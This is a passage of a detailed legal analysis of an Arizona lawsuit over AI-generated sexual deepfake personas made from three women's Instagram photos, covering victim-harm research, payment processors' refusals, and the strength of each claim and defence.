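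Laws against sexual deepfakes have not clearly made them less common. Shultz found that exposure was no lower in countries with such laws, and suspects weak enforcement is the reason. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, also found that people in countries with specific laws still reported being victims. Neither comparison can show how common the abuse would have been without the laws.

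### Harm when the images circulate

Flynn and colleagues also interviewed fifteen Australians, eleven of them women, who had been victims of sexual deepfakes or of threats to make or share them. The interviewees described anxiety, depression, shame and strained family relationships, and one woman said she had drunk heavily.

Several worried about work. One woman found that someone had put sexual deepfakes of her on a fake OnlyFans page. One of her managers followed the page and told her he had thought it was "a side hustle". Another woman, who worked with children in a small community, feared that someone would report her to her employer. The first case closely resembles the plaintiffs' allegations because the personas' Fanvue pages also made it look as though a recognizable woman was selling explicit content.

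The interviews also give some support to the plaintiffs' fears for their safety. One victim saw how many of her followers tried to join a fake account in her name, and worried that men who thought she was sexually available would pursue her. Another received threats of violence against herself and her mother, though it is unclear whether the senders had seen the images. The interviews do not show how often someone who has seen such images approaches the victim in person.

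Victims of deepfakes found it exhausting to keep explaining that the pictures were fake, and some doubted that the police would believe them. This harm seems particular to deepfakes, because a woman whose former partner leaks a real photograph does not have to prove that the body isn't hers.

Fifteen interviews can show how severe the effects may be, but not how common they are. In the RMIT survey, almost 87% of the victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances, and women reported more fear and more damage to their health than men did. But one effect could be anything from a few bad days to a lost job. The survey found only about 500 victims, of whom only about 140 were women if women made up half of all respondents. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* lists Google's Trust & Safety researchers as partners in its work on the subject.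 Google makes image models, but the lead author, Nicola Henry, called on technology companies to take more responsibility for preventing the abuse.

The evidence supports the claim that public sexual deepfakes can do serious harm, though each plaintiff will still have to prove her own losses. Flynn and colleagues describe a three-country study in which people judged male victims to be less harmed than female victims, and Black women less harmed than Asian or white women. If jurors make similar assumptions, they could award different sums to people with the same injuries.

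Removing the images may not end the distress. Victims told Flynn and colleagues that they could never be certain every copy was gone. Shultz found that 47 Google results from a deepfake site still came up more than a month after the authorities had seized it.

### Harm when an image stays private

A woman who knows that someone has made a sexual deepfake of her can suffer even if it is never published. One victim told Flynn and colleagues that she had "really bad anxiety" because its maker might share it at any time. Another said that not knowing whether the image would be shared was as bad as having it shared, since she could not take down an image she could not find. Others had stopped posting pictures or avoided social events.

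If a woman never learns that someone has made a sexual deepfake of her, surveys and interviews cannot detect any effect on her. The case against making the image then depends on her right to decide how others use her likeness sexually, which is a moral and legal argument rather than an empirical finding. In *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) asked 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States to judge short scenarios, and found that opinions varied with who was in the image, the relationship between the people involved and what the maker did with the image.

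Many people who make sexual deepfakes don't think they are hurting anyone. One told Flynn and colleagues that it was "just a bit of banter", and PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes similar attitudes in a study across three regions, though the study relied on what people were willing to admit. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* cites earlier research in which people said they had shared intimate images for fun or for approval online. The victim may be just as distressed whatever the motive, but the motive could matter for the count under Section 13-1425, which requires an intent to harm.

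The RMIT figure of 87% combines people whose images circulated with people who faced only a threat, so it cannot show which group fared worse. The research is therefore most useful to the plaintiffs for the clips and paid pages that other people saw, and much less useful for pictures that a CreatorCore subscriber may have generated and never posted. That could change if each woman learns from server records in discovery how many such pictures exist, because the interviews suggest that learning this would itself be distressing.

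## How the women found out, and what Instagram and the payment companies did in 2025

In July 2025, posts showing AI copies of the three women went viral. People who knew the women recognized them and sent them the images. According to *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, this was the first the women had heard of the business. One of them told FOX 10 Phoenix that a clip "got sent around and people saw it and were sending it to me".

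Nick Brand, one of the women's lawyers, alleged that the men told customers to copy women with modest followings instead of well-known influencers, to reduce the risk of legal trouble. His remark is in *Arizona women sue over alleged AI deepfakes made from stolen social media* (2026), an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted on its news page. Few strangers would recognize a woman with a modest following, but the advice failed once millions of people had watched a clip, because some of them knew her.

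### What the women have said about the effects

The women have described the effects only in short statements to reporters. One said that her bosses, possible future employers and people she knew were "looking at me in a different light". The Independent took the quote from her interview with a local news site. The lawyers say the women's employers had asked them to keep up a social media presence to bring in customers. That made it hard for them to leave Instagram or keep their public pictures separate from their jobs. None of these statements mentions a dismissal or a failed job application, so the women will need other evidence for the income they say they lost.

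In another interview quoted by The Independent, a plaintiff said she felt "scared and defeated" and had a lot of anxiety. The woman who spoke to FOX 10 feared that people would find the images and that someone was still making new ones. Even if the existing posts were removed, anyone who still had an adapter of her could make more.

The women also fear that a customer might track one of them down. Their lawyers say Fanvue's customers are anonymous and live all over the world, so the women cannot know whom to avoid. The lawyers describe this as a danger but do not allege that a customer has approached any of them.

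### Summer 2025: Stripe objects to the sexual images

CreatorCore charged its subscribers through Stripe, a large payment company. In the summer of 2025, Stripe allegedly looked into the business after CreatorCore's payments passed a certain threshold. The lawyers say Stripe learned that the software made personas from real women and could produce sexual images of them. Stripe then allegedly told the men that it would stop processing payments unless they removed the sexual images.

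The lawyers present this as an objection to pornography made without women's consent. But they also write that the men could have stayed with Stripe by deleting the explicit content. Subscribers could then have kept making clothed copies of real women, even though Stripe allegedly knew about the copying. Perhaps Stripe was mainly concerned about sexual material of any kind. This fits the lawyers' summary of what the men learned from other companies: "no one likes processing NSFW due to high risk and legal issues".

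The reason for each refusal matters because the lawyers treat every refusal as a warning to the men that they were wronging women. A company that refuses all pornography, including films with willing performers, gives no such warning. Stripe's messages to the men should show why it objected.

The men allegedly chose to leave Stripe, at a cost of $150,000. The lawyers do not explain the sum. They write that the men could have "kept" it on Stripe, so it may have been an account balance or subscription income they could no longer collect. The lawyers also write that the men "lit $150,000.00 on fire", which sounds more like a post in the subscriber chats than a lawyer's sentence. If the figure came from the chats, the men had a reason to exaggerate it, because they were telling paying customers how hard they had fought to keep the feature.

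Even if the figure is accurate, leaving Stripe could have made commercial sense. Subscribers paid about $40 extra a month for explicit content, so 1,250 of them would have made up the $150,000 loss in three months. If all 8,000 reported subscribers were paying, CreatorCore would have taken in that much in less than three weeks, even on the cheapest plan. The lawyers say removing the explicit content would have ruined the product for people selling on Fanvue.

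### Ten refusals and a shutdown

The men then allegedly approached other payment companies, which refused them for the same reason. The lawyers put the number of refusals at ten in some paragraphs and at more than ten in others. Counting Stripe would explain some of the difference, but in one paragraph they count more than ten refusals during the search for Stripe's replacement. ABC15 Arizona described the companies as "mainstream". The lawyers do not, and they name none of the companies in their account of the search.

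CreatorCore closed during the search. The lawyers say it paid fal for every persona, image and video, so without a way to charge subscribers, the men would have lost money on each one. In the chats, subscribers complained that they could not make new material for their customers and kept asking when they could start again.

The lawyers say that nobody generated explicit images through CreatorCore while it was closed, but they do not say how long the closure lasted. It would not have affected pictures that subscribers had already made, and the lawyers do not say that the Fanvue pages closed too. Even so, losing a payment company seems to have interrupted the production of new images more effectively than anything the women could do themselves.

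### Phyziro takes the business

The search ended when Phyziro, a payment processor in Texas, agreed to handle CreatorCore's payments with the explicit content still available. The lawyers argue that without Phyziro the men could not have profited from sexual images and would have had to give them up. That is hard to establish, because the men had kept going after ten refusals and might have found another willing company.

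The lawyers use the phrase "upon information and belief" for only two parts of the payment episode, but some of the other allegations are less certain than their wording suggests.

| Allegation | How the lawyers state it | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|
| The volume of payments led Stripe to review CreatorCore | Upon information and belief in one paragraph, as fact in a later one | Not given |
| Other payment companies refused the business over sexual images | As fact | The men's posts in the subscriber chats |
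| Phyziro ran identity and background checks on the men and CreatorCore | Upon information and belief | Not given |
| Phyziro knew what the software could do | As fact | Not given |
| Phyziro knew that other companies had refused | As fact | Not given |

The posts about the refusals are useful evidence against the men, who would find it hard to deny what they told their own customers. The posts are weaker evidence against Phyziro, because the men could have told subscribers about ten refusals without telling Phyziro about any of them. If Phyziro ran background checks, they might have covered only the men's identities and where they did business. Phyziro's application forms and emails would show what the men disclosed to the company.

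In the statement that MEXC carried, Phyziro called the accusations materially false and described itself as a provider of neutral tools with "no duty to monitor" what its users, or their users, do. It also claimed protection under Section 230, the US federal law that shields online services from many claims over content that others supply. Whether the company owed the women any legal duty is a separate question for the court.

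Much of the statement concerns conduct that Phyziro says it could not see, but the lawyers mainly accuse it of understanding the business before accepting it. A processor could know that its client sells software for making sexual images without knowing about any particular image. The quoted passages do not address what the men told Phyziro or whether it knew about the earlier refusals. They also use contract-like language, such as "the Member and Manager", which refers to the people who own and run a limited liability company.

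The Independent, FOX 10, ABC15 and Axios quoted no statement about the case from Instagram, Stripe, Fanvue or Whop. Schultz did not respond to The Independent. FOX 10 and Axios could not reach the defendants.

### Autumn 2025: rules against the conduct

By autumn, Fanvue's guidelines required a real person's documented consent for an AI replica, which clearly covered the alleged conduct. But the defendants' course allegedly told subscribers that the identity document they gave Fanvue did not have to match the face on the account. Fanvue allows this mismatch for invented personas, so a seller could pass off a copy of a real woman as an invented one.

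Whop could see the method more directly because it hosted one of the courses and a paid chat. One of the course modules was titled "NSFW Generations". A reviewer could have learned from the title that the course covered explicit material, but would have had to open the lessons to learn that the women were real and had not consented.

Instagram's rules also seem to have covered some of the posts. In January 2026, 404 Media found that AI personas' fake bedroom pictures with celebrities broke two Instagram policies, because the celebrities had not consented and the accounts did not disclose the use of AI. The plaintiffs hadn't consented either. Whether the defendants broke the disclosure policy is less clear, since some of their advertisements said that the woman was not real. The personas' own accounts would have broken it more clearly, because they allegedly presented her as a real person.

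After learning of the images in July, the women asked Instagram to remove the posts and the accounts profiting from them. The lawyers do not say exactly when. On 6 November, Instagram allegedly suspended one of Schultz's accounts and restored it within hours, with the posts of the plaintiffs still up.

The lawyers place the suspension directly after the women's requests but do not say that the requests led to it or explain why Instagram reversed it. Schultz may have appealed, or an automated system may have suspended the account for an unrelated reason. Instagram's internal records could show whether anyone there compared the posts with the women's photographs. Federal law did not require Instagram to remove such images on request until May 2026.

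A lasting suspension would have helped only a little, because more than fifty accounts were allegedly spreading the same advertising. In February 2026, after the women sued, The Independent still found many AI-generated pictures of scantily clad women on Schultz's Instagram page, which had 46,000 followers. The article does not say whether any of them showed the plaintiffs, or whether this was the account Instagram had suspended.

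### Why reporting by victims fails

Axios noted that most laws on sexual deepfakes leave it to victims to find and report the images. Nobody notifies a woman when a stranger copies her photographs, so she has to find the images herself or hear about them from someone who recognizes her. Brand told Axios that most women find out only when it is "way too damn late", because an acquaintance has already seen the images.

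The business allegedly posted suggestive clips publicly but kept the explicit pictures on paid pages and in private chats, where the women depicted were least likely to see them. A woman who suspected something would have had to subscribe to a page that was impersonating her, and even then she would not have seen pictures that the seller had made for one customer and sent only to him. Reporting the public clips to Instagram could get those advertisements removed but leave the pornography online.

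The three plaintiffs were also more likely to find out than most of the women whose photos were used. The sellers allegedly used the plaintiffs' likenesses to advertise the whole business, and one video drew more than 16 million views. An ordinary CreatorCore subscriber might have shown his persona to a few hundred strangers, none of whom had met the woman. By August 2025, subscribers had allegedly made more than 20,000 personas, and many of the women whose photos were used may still not know.

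Automated searches do not easily fill this gap. Fortune (2024) reported that slight alterations made the images stolen by earlier face-swapping accounts hard for software to detect, and that social media companies had made it difficult for the owners to get them removed. One woman discovered the practice when she saw footage she had shot at her family's home on Instagram with someone else's face. She could point to her original video, but a plaintiff in the Arizona lawsuit may have no original to show because the software generated the whole picture.

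Instagram could search for a woman's face instead of a particular picture. It would then need reference photographs of everyone who wanted protection, and a way to tell a fake from a picture posted by the woman or a friend. It would also have to search for the faces of women who had never asked for protection, or women would still need to know they were at risk before the system could help them.

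The number of payments allegedly prompted Stripe's review, without a report from a victim. The review covered the company selling the tool, whereas a report to Instagram concerned one post or account at a time. But the business had to grow before Stripe looked at it, and the men could move it to another payment processor. The lawyers do not say that Stripe tried to warn any of the women whose pictures CreatorCore was using.

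## The claims against the people accused of running the business

Nine of the seventeen counts concern what Schultz, the two Webbs and their businesses allegedly did with the women's photographs. The women's lawyers cite no Arizona law that lets the target of a sexual deepfake sue over it directly. They have to bring older types of claims over the same events, each of which covers only part of the alleged conduct.

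None of the defendants had responded when Axios reported on the case in March 2026. Every defence to these claims is therefore an argument the law allows the men to make, not a position they have taken.

| Count | Claim | What the women have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Negligence | The defendant owed them a duty of care, broke it and so caused them harm |
| X | Negligence per se, using Section 13-1425 | The defendant broke a statute that protects people like them from this kind of injury, and so caused them harm |
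| XI | Right of publicity | The defendant used their likeness to his own advantage without consent, and this injured them |
| XII | False light | The defendant publicly gave a false and highly offensive impression of them, and knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk |
| XIII | Conversion | The defendant took control of their property so completely that he should pay its full value |
| XIV | Unjust enrichment | The defendant gained at their expense without justification, and they have no other legal remedy |
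| XV | Negligence per se, using the identity theft law | The same as Count X, but for Section 13-2008 |
| XVI | Defamation per se | The defendant told someone else a false and damaging thing about them, and was at least careless about the truth |

### How Section 13-1425 came to cover fakes

Count X is the only count that uses a statute written to cover realistic fakes. Section 13-1425 is a criminal law, and its text gives victims no right to sue, so the women's lawyers rely on negligence per se. If they show that a defendant broke the statute, the court can treat the violation itself as carelessness. The women would still have to prove that the violation caused their losses.

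The heading of Count X cites the wrong statute number, "13-1245", and the lawyers repeat the error later in the count. They also give the right number, along with the statute's title and much of its text, so it is clear which law they mean. Judges routinely let lawyers correct such errors.

Arizona's first version of the law made it a crime to share a nude or sexual picture of someone if the sharer knew, or should have known, that the person had not consented (LegiScan, *AZ HB2515*, 2014; Justia, *Unlawful distribution of images; state of nudity; classification; definitions*, 2015). Booksellers and publishers challenged the law in federal court because they feared it could apply to legitimate books and news photographs. In 2016, legislators rewrote the law to require an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown.

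Arizona extended its law against unlawful disclosure of nude or sexual images to realistic fakes in 2025, not in 2023 as Axios reported. The governor approved the change, the Arizona State Legislature's *computer-generated pictorial representations; unlawful disclosure* (2025), on 2 May 2025. The requirements listed in a May 2024 copy of the statute, WomensLaw's *Unlawful disclosure of images depicting states of nudity or specific sexual activities*, do not mention fakes. The older definition of "image" in FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 13. Criminal Code § 13-1425* covers only a photograph, videotape, film or digital recording.

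| | 2014 version | Version in force until September 2025 | Version since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures covered | Photographs, videotapes, films, digital recordings | The same | Realistic fakes as well |
| Required state of mind | Knew or should have known there was no consent | Intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce | The same |
| Expectation of privacy | Not required | Required | Not required for a fake that someone else made |

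The 2014 version of the law did not mention fakes, but its wording on consent would have helped the women's case much more than the present wording on intent. The men allegedly never asked for consent, and it is hard to see how they could have believed they had it.

According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1462*, the House reduced the penalty for disclosing a fake from a felony to a misdemeanour. It also removed wording about how a picture was digitally altered, so the lawyers don't have to prove which AI model made an image, only that it looks like a genuine picture of the woman.

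The new wording was not yet in force when the women found the images. According to the fact sheet, it took effect on the general effective date for that year's laws, which the Arizona House of Representatives' *2025 Summary of Legislation* (2025) gives as 26 September 2025. Changes to criminal law normally apply only to later conduct. For anything done before that date, the men could argue that an AI picture is not a photograph or recording of anyone. The lawyers might reply that a generated video is a "digital recording", but if the law already covered such videos, the legislators would have had little reason to add fakes in 2025.

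Count X gives no dates for the explicit pictures. To use the new wording, the women need evidence that the men disclosed some of these pictures after 26 September, only 118 days before the lawsuit was filed. The posts that Instagram restored in November fall within this period, but the lawyers do not say that those posts showed nudity. An explicit picture still available on a Fanvue page in October would be more useful evidence, because the women could argue that the men were still displaying it even if they had uploaded it months earlier.

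### Disclosing an image and making one

The current text of the Arizona State Legislature's *Unlawful disclosure of images depicting states of nudity or specific sexual activities* defines disclosing an image as to "display, distribute, publish, advertise or offer" it. This definition does not include creating an image, so a CreatorCore subscriber who generated a nude picture of a plaintiff and kept it to himself would not have broken this law.

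Most of what the men allegedly did went further than that. They are accused of putting explicit pictures on paid pages, sending them to customers and posting them in the subscriber chats. The word "offer" may also cover a locked picture that a customer never paid to open. Selling an adapter fits less well, because an adapter is a file for making pictures, not a picture of anyone.

Proving who disclosed each picture will be harder, because several subscribers allegedly made personas of the same women. The lawyers say the defendants ran one plaintiff's Fanvue account themselves, so she may be able to use the account records to connect explicit pictures to them. The lawyers will need evidence that Lucas Webb personally disclosed a nude picture of a plaintiff. Earning commissions by promoting the software would not be enough for this count.

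The statute exempts images of "voluntary exposure in a public or commercial setting". The men could point out that the women chose to post on Instagram, but the women were clothed in the pictures they posted and did not choose the nudity in the fakes.

### Is a woman identifiable if the persona was altered?

Section 13-1425 applies only if viewers can identify the woman from the image or from information displayed with it. The men could cite the course's advice to "change" the woman and argue that a persona with a new name and a somewhat different face is no longer her.

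The statute does not require an exact copy or a real name, and requiring every viewer to recognize the woman would make little sense. Her friends may recognize her in a picture even if a paying stranger does not. In Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds to create AI porn influencers* (2026), one plaintiff recalled that a follower messaged her about pictures of a woman who looked exactly like her. She opened the link and saw what appeared to be her face on a body that matched hers even in small details. The follower's unprompted recognition is better evidence that she is identifiable than a comparison of photographs by her lawyers.

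But the follower had seen Instagram clips of a scantily dressed woman, and Count X requires nudity or a sexual act, so the lawyers also have to show that someone could identify each plaintiff in the explicit pictures. This should not be difficult if the same persona appeared in the clips and on the paid page they linked to. It would be harder if someone had blended the face from several women's photographs, because a friend might notice a resemblance without being able to say that the picture showed the plaintiff.

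### Expectation of privacy

In *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, the lawyers quote the privacy requirement but stop before the sentence that waives it for fakes. They argue that the women had a reasonable expectation of privacy because they had never published nude pictures of themselves or given any to the defendants.

The lawyers don't need this argument under the 2025 wording, because the requirement still applies to a fake only if the woman shown in it created or altered it herself. Nobody suggests that the plaintiffs did. The lawyers do need the argument for pictures disclosed before 26 September 2025, and the men could respond that an invented body reveals nothing private about the real one. That distinction would be little comfort to a woman whose friends believe they have seen her naked, but it might have mattered under the older wording.

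### Was the aim to harm the women or to make money?

Intent is the hardest part of Count X to prove. Under the statute, the intent behind the disclosure is what matters. Axios reported instead that the women's lawyers must prove that someone created the pornography with an intent to harass or harm, and that they believe they can. The two intents can differ, since a man might make a picture for his own use and publish it months later to hurt the woman, or make it in anger and never show anyone.

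The men could answer that they wanted to make money, not to humiliate the women. The women's own lawyers support this when they write that the defendants knew their conduct was wrong but continued "strictly for financial benefit". The men also allegedly chose women who were unlikely to find out and took steps to conceal who was making the explicit pictures. Someone who wants to humiliate a woman usually wants her, or people she knows, to see the picture, while this business worked best if she never heard of it.

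The lawyers reply that the men knew publishing the pictures would cause the women serious emotional distress and financial injury, both of which the statute includes in its definition of harm. In ordinary injury cases, courts often treat someone who knows that harm is practically certain as having intended it, even if causing harm wasn't their goal.

Arizona's criminal code defines intent more narrowly. Under Section 13-105, a person acts "with the intent to" cause a result if causing it is that person's objective, while "knowingly" refers to awareness. Because Count X depends on a criminal statute, the men have a strong argument that the narrower definition applies. If a judge agrees, the women could lose this count even if they prove the copying, the nudity and the publication.

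The plaintiffs can answer that people may have more than one objective and that juries often have to infer what someone wanted from what he did. Their lawyers say men in the subscriber chats expressed contempt for women and discussed how they would degrade the women they had chosen. Those messages would help more if they were about the plaintiffs than if they showed only general contempt, because the statute requires an intent to harm the particular person in the picture.

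The definition of harm also includes financial injury, and the lawyers say the men used the women's likenesses without paying. If an unpaid fee is a financial injury, the men arguably intended it, since the business depended on not paying. The men could answer that intending to save money is different from intending to make the women poorer.

Their later conduct might be better evidence. If the men kept publishing explicit pictures of the plaintiffs after learning that the women were distressed and wanted the pictures removed, a jury might doubt that the men were thinking only about sales. The lawyers say the women complained to Instagram, but they don't say Instagram passed the complaints on to the men.

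A judge may also be reluctant to interpret the intent requirement loosely, since legislators added it after a free speech challenge. The federal Take It Down Act is easier to satisfy on this point because it also covers publication that causes harm, even if no one intended the harm.

### Negligence when the acts were deliberate

Counts I and II allege carelessness. Count I alleges that Schultz, the two Webbs and an unnamed promoter downloaded the women's photographs, made sexual images from them and published the results without the women's permission. Count II adds AI ModelForge and CreatorCore as defendants and also covers the courses, software, advertising and ready-made personas.

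An obvious objection to a negligence claim is that downloading a woman's photographs, generating nude pictures of her and selling subscriptions to them are deliberate acts. In *Ryan v. Napier* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court held that negligence and intent are mutually exclusive grounds for liability. A sheriff's deputy had released a police dog on a driver, and the court held that the driver could not sue for negligence over a deliberate use of force.

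The women could reply that the men acted deliberately but may not have intended the injury. If a jury believes the men thought only about money and ignored what would happen to the women, "careless" fairly describes their attitude to the harm. The argument about profit that could defeat Count X would then help the women here. It would not remove every difficulty with Count X, because the lawyers are using a claim about carelessness to enforce a statute about deliberate harm.

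The men could also deny that they owed the women a duty of care, which the women's lawyers assert in one sentence. In *Quiroz v. ALCOA* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court held that a duty must come from a special relationship or from public policy, which courts mostly find in statutes. Foreseeable harm alone does not create one. The men and the women were strangers, so the women's lawyers would probably have to use Section 13-1425 or the identity theft law as evidence of public policy. Arizona courts have also been cautious about awarding damages for negligence when the only injury is distress, without physical harm or lasting illness.

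Including the negligence counts still makes sense because they do not require proof that anyone meant to hurt the women. They might also be the only claims an insurer would pay, since insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

The plaintiffs' lawyers accuse all four individuals of the same wrongdoing in the same words, including selling ready-made personas of their clients. Lucas Webb, whose alleged role was narrower, could separately ask the judge to make the lawyers specify which of these things he allegedly did.

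### What CreatorCore's terms prove

CreatorCore's terms of service required consent for content showing real people and prohibited training models on "illegal, harmful, or exploitative material". The plaintiffs' lawyers cite these rules as evidence that the defendants knew they needed the women's permission.

Schultz and Jackson Webb allegedly taught subscribers to do what the company's terms forbade. That would make it difficult for them to claim that they had tried to enforce the rule, and almost as difficult to claim that they had never thought about consent. If the terms were the only evidence, the men might be able to argue that the rules show a company trying to prevent abuse, and that start-ups often copy their terms from other companies and nobody reads them.

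The terms are stronger evidence against CreatorCore, which published them, and whoever wrote or approved them than against Lucas Webb, unless he read them when he signed up as a user. They prove only that a defendant knew consent was necessary. That would have been nearly enough under the 2014 version of Section 13-1425, but the present version requires an intent to harm. The terms are more useful for negligence and punitive damages, where knowingly ignoring a risk matters.

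### Identity theft

Count XV is a claim under Section 13-2008, Arizona's identity theft law. The law prohibits knowingly taking or using another person's identifying information without consent, with the intent to use that person's identity "for any unlawful purpose" or to cause a loss. The lawyers say the men took the women's identities by taking their images and likenesses.

The men are not accused of opening bank accounts in the women's names, but Arizona's definition of personal identifying information includes photographs, and the men allegedly downloaded and used the women's photographs without asking. Their better argument is that they did not take anyone's "identity". They gave at least one persona a different name, and they could argue that they used a woman's face for an invented person.

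Under this count, unlike Count X, the women don't have to prove an intent to harm them if they can prove another unlawful purpose. Their lawyers don't clearly identify one there, but the facts they allege suggest it could have been fraud. The men allegedly used the women's photographs to get money from Fanvue customers by pretending that a real woman was writing to them. If the women argued this, the men would point to the AI tag that Fanvue puts on such accounts, and the case would partly depend on what the customers had seen.

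### Commercial use of a likeness

The right of publicity claim, Count XI, is probably the women's strongest. The Arizona Court of Appeals recognized the right in *In re Estate of Reynolds* (2014). It bars the use of someone's name, likeness or other signs of identity for trade without their consent. The women do not have to prove nudity, a false statement or an intent to harm, so this claim also covers the clothed clips that fall outside Section 13-1425.

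The allegations fit the claim well, because the men are accused of using the women's likenesses in the course modules, on CreatorCore's homepage and in social media advertisements. A caption saying that the woman shown was AI-generated would be no defence, because the advertiser would still be using a real woman's face to sell something.

The best argument the men could make is that the money came from the persona they had built, not from the identity of an unknown woman. A company that puts a film star in an advertisement benefits from her fame, but these customers had never heard of the plaintiffs. The women's lawyers can answer that the men chose these women for their looks and needed a real face to keep the pictures consistent. The women's social media work for their employers also suggests that their pictures had some commercial value before the men used them.

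Changing the face might help the men more here than under the criminal statute. If they had altered a persona so much that nobody could recognize the woman, they would have used her photographs but not her likeness. That is hard to argue about the personas in the viral clips, because friends and followers recognized the plaintiffs.

### Can "She's not real" defame someone?

Defamation and false light claims both depend on a false impression. In their defense, the men could point to several of their own captions, where they told viewers that the woman was not real. A viewer who believed the caption would not think that a plaintiff had posed for the clip.

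This is a good defence to a defamation claim over those advertisements, but not over the paid pages, where the men allegedly let customers believe that the woman in the explicit pictures was real and was writing to them. A picture can imply a fact without words, and these allegedly implied that she had undressed or had sex for the camera and was selling the results. A caption on Instagram could not correct that impression for customers who never saw it.

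The audience for the pictures makes defamation harder to prove, however. Defamation concerns damage to reputation, so someone who saw the explicit pictures must have connected them with the plaintiff. The people who recognized the women in July 2025 had seen viral posts, some of which may have carried the "not real" captions, and the customers who bought the explicit pictures were mostly strangers. The women need evidence from people who knew them and saw sexual material that looked genuine. Such a person might have followed the link from a clip to the paid page and believed the pictures were real, like the manager in Flynn and colleagues' interviews.

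"Per se" in Count XVI means that the statement is so plainly damaging that the court can presume harm. One traditional category of such statements is false accusations of serious sexual misconduct by the plaintiff. The women's lawyers instead apply the phrase to the men, writing that their defamation of the women "constitutes serious sexual misconduct". The men could also argue that selling nude pictures of oneself is legal and therefore not misconduct. If a judge agreed, the women would have to prove how the pictures had damaged them, for example with testimony from employers.

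The lawyers also write that the defendants published explicit pictures "to themselves and others for personal use". Showing a picture only to oneself cannot be defamation, because defamation requires another person to see it.

False light, Count XII, is a better claim against the advertisements. It protects people from offensive false impressions even if their reputation does not suffer, and the Arizona Supreme Court recognized it as a separate claim in *Godbehere v. Phoenix Newspapers* (1989). The lawyers say that the men made it look as if the women approved of the business and took part in it. A caption saying that the woman in the clip is AI-generated does not correct this, because someone who recognized a plaintiff could believe the caption and still assume that she had sold the men the right to copy her. Fanvue's own rules allow AI replicas of people who consent. The claim requires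 wide publicity. The men might say that few viewers knew the plaintiff and that the rest would form no impression of her, but the clips had millions of views.

### Can someone "convert" a face?

Count XIII alleges conversion, the civil claim for taking or keeping another person's property. Typically, someone takes a car or refuses to return jewellery, and the court orders them to pay its value. The women's lawyers say their clients own their images, their likenesses and every unauthorized copy made from them.

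The conversion claim is probably the weakest of the nine counts. Courts have traditionally limited conversion to physical things and to rights represented by a document, such as a share certificate. The men also took nothing that the women could no longer use, since each woman still had her photographs and her face. If the women's lawyers base the claim on the photographs themselves, the men could argue that federal copyright law governs the copying of pictures and overrides state claims that protect the same rights.

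An adapter is a more interesting case because its owner can sell or withhold it. But the women never possessed the file, so they would still be asking for ownership of something the men made.

Losing this count would make little difference to them, because the publicity claim covers the same conduct and the lawyers ask for the same money under both.

Count XIV, unjust enrichment, avoids the ownership problem because it depends on whether it would be unfair for the men to keep what they earned. The lawyers list seven sources of profit, including the advertising, the paid pages and the ready-made personas. But the claim is meant for cases with no other legal remedy, and the men could argue that the publicity claim provides one. Plaintiffs often include both claims and let the court decide later which one applies, so this count is most useful if the publicity claim fails.

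### Were the women in time?

The women sued less than seven months after discovering the images. Arizona allows one year to sue for defamation and two years for negligence and conversion, so the claims over the viral posts of July 2025 appear to be in time even without an extension.

Claims about the early years of the business are less secure. Counting back from 22 January 2026, the one-year limit reaches to January 2025 and the two-year limit to January 2024. The men had allegedly started the business about a year before January 2024. For older negligence claims, the women can use Arizona's discovery rule, which starts the clock when a person knew or should have known of the injury and its cause. The women had no obvious reason to search for themselves on paid pornography pages.

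The rule is stricter for defamation, where the one-year limit normally runs from the date of publication and does not restart when new people view the same publication. Arizona courts have made an exception for statements that the victim was unlikely to discover, such as those in confidential files. Private chats and paid pages might qualify. The men could also argue that this limit applies to the false light claims, because those concern the same publications.

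The time limits may matter more for the unidentified subscribers. The year that began in July 2025 ended in July 2026. If the lawyers learn a subscriber's name after that, he could argue that it is too late to sue him for defamation over a picture the women already knew about. The lawyers would have to persuade the judge that adding his name counts as part of the original filing.

### The money, and no request to delete the images

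In counts X to XV, the lawyers claim the fair market value of every use of the women's likenesses, plus the revenue the defendants earned from those uses. These claims overlap, because a woman who had agreed to a fee would not normally have received all the revenue as well. Because the lawyers ask for revenue instead of profit, the amount would include money the men had paid to suppliers such as fal.

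The largest dispute may be about how much of the income came from these three women. If CreatorCore took in $240,000 a month, the low estimate for 8,000 subscribers, and a court divided that equally among 20,000 personas, the three plaintiffs' share would be $36 a month. The plaintiffs' lawyers would answer that the women were the faces of the business and helped sell every subscription. A reasonable figure is probably far above $36 and well below the whole income, but calculating it would require records of which advertisements brought in customers.

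Punitive damages could add much more. Arizona requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had what its courts call an "evil mind", meaning that he intended to injure the plaintiff or knew he was creating a substantial risk of serious harm and continued anyway. In *Swift Transportation v. Carman* (2022), the Arizona Supreme Court emphasized that gross negligence alone is not enough.

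Wanting money is a much weaker defence here than in Count X, because consciously ignoring a serious risk is enough. The lawyers can use CreatorCore's consent terms, the caption about the "most unethical way to make money online" and the subscriber chats, in which the men allegedly worried about whether the business was legal. They also rely on the payment companies' refusals, although those may have been about pornography in general. The men could say that the caption was a joke to attract attention, but it would be harder to explain their private worries about being sued that way.

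Arizona normally makes each defendant pay only for his own share of the fault, but people who knowingly agree to commit an intentional wrong together can each owe the full amount. Negligence is easier to prove in some respects, but proving a deliberate joint plan would make it easier for the women to collect damages if one of the men had no money.

In several counts, the women's lawyers write that the defendants are causing "irreparable harm" to the women's reputations. The phrase means that money alone cannot repair the damage, and lawyers usually use it when they want an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. These lawyers do not expressly ask for one, though they could still amend the complaint or rely on its general request for other relief. An injunction could require Schultz and CreatorCore to delete the adapters they hold and close any accounts they run in the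 women's likenesses. It would be much harder to enforce against unidentified subscribers who have already downloaded the pictures.

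## The claims against the software, the AI model host and the payment company

The other eight counts concern the tools and services behind the alleged business. They cover the courses and CreatorCore, which the men sold, and two companies that supplied CreatorCore, fal and Phyziro. The women's lawyers do not allege that either company ever dealt with the women, so they have to explain why the companies owed them any protection.

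| Counts | Subject | Defendants | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
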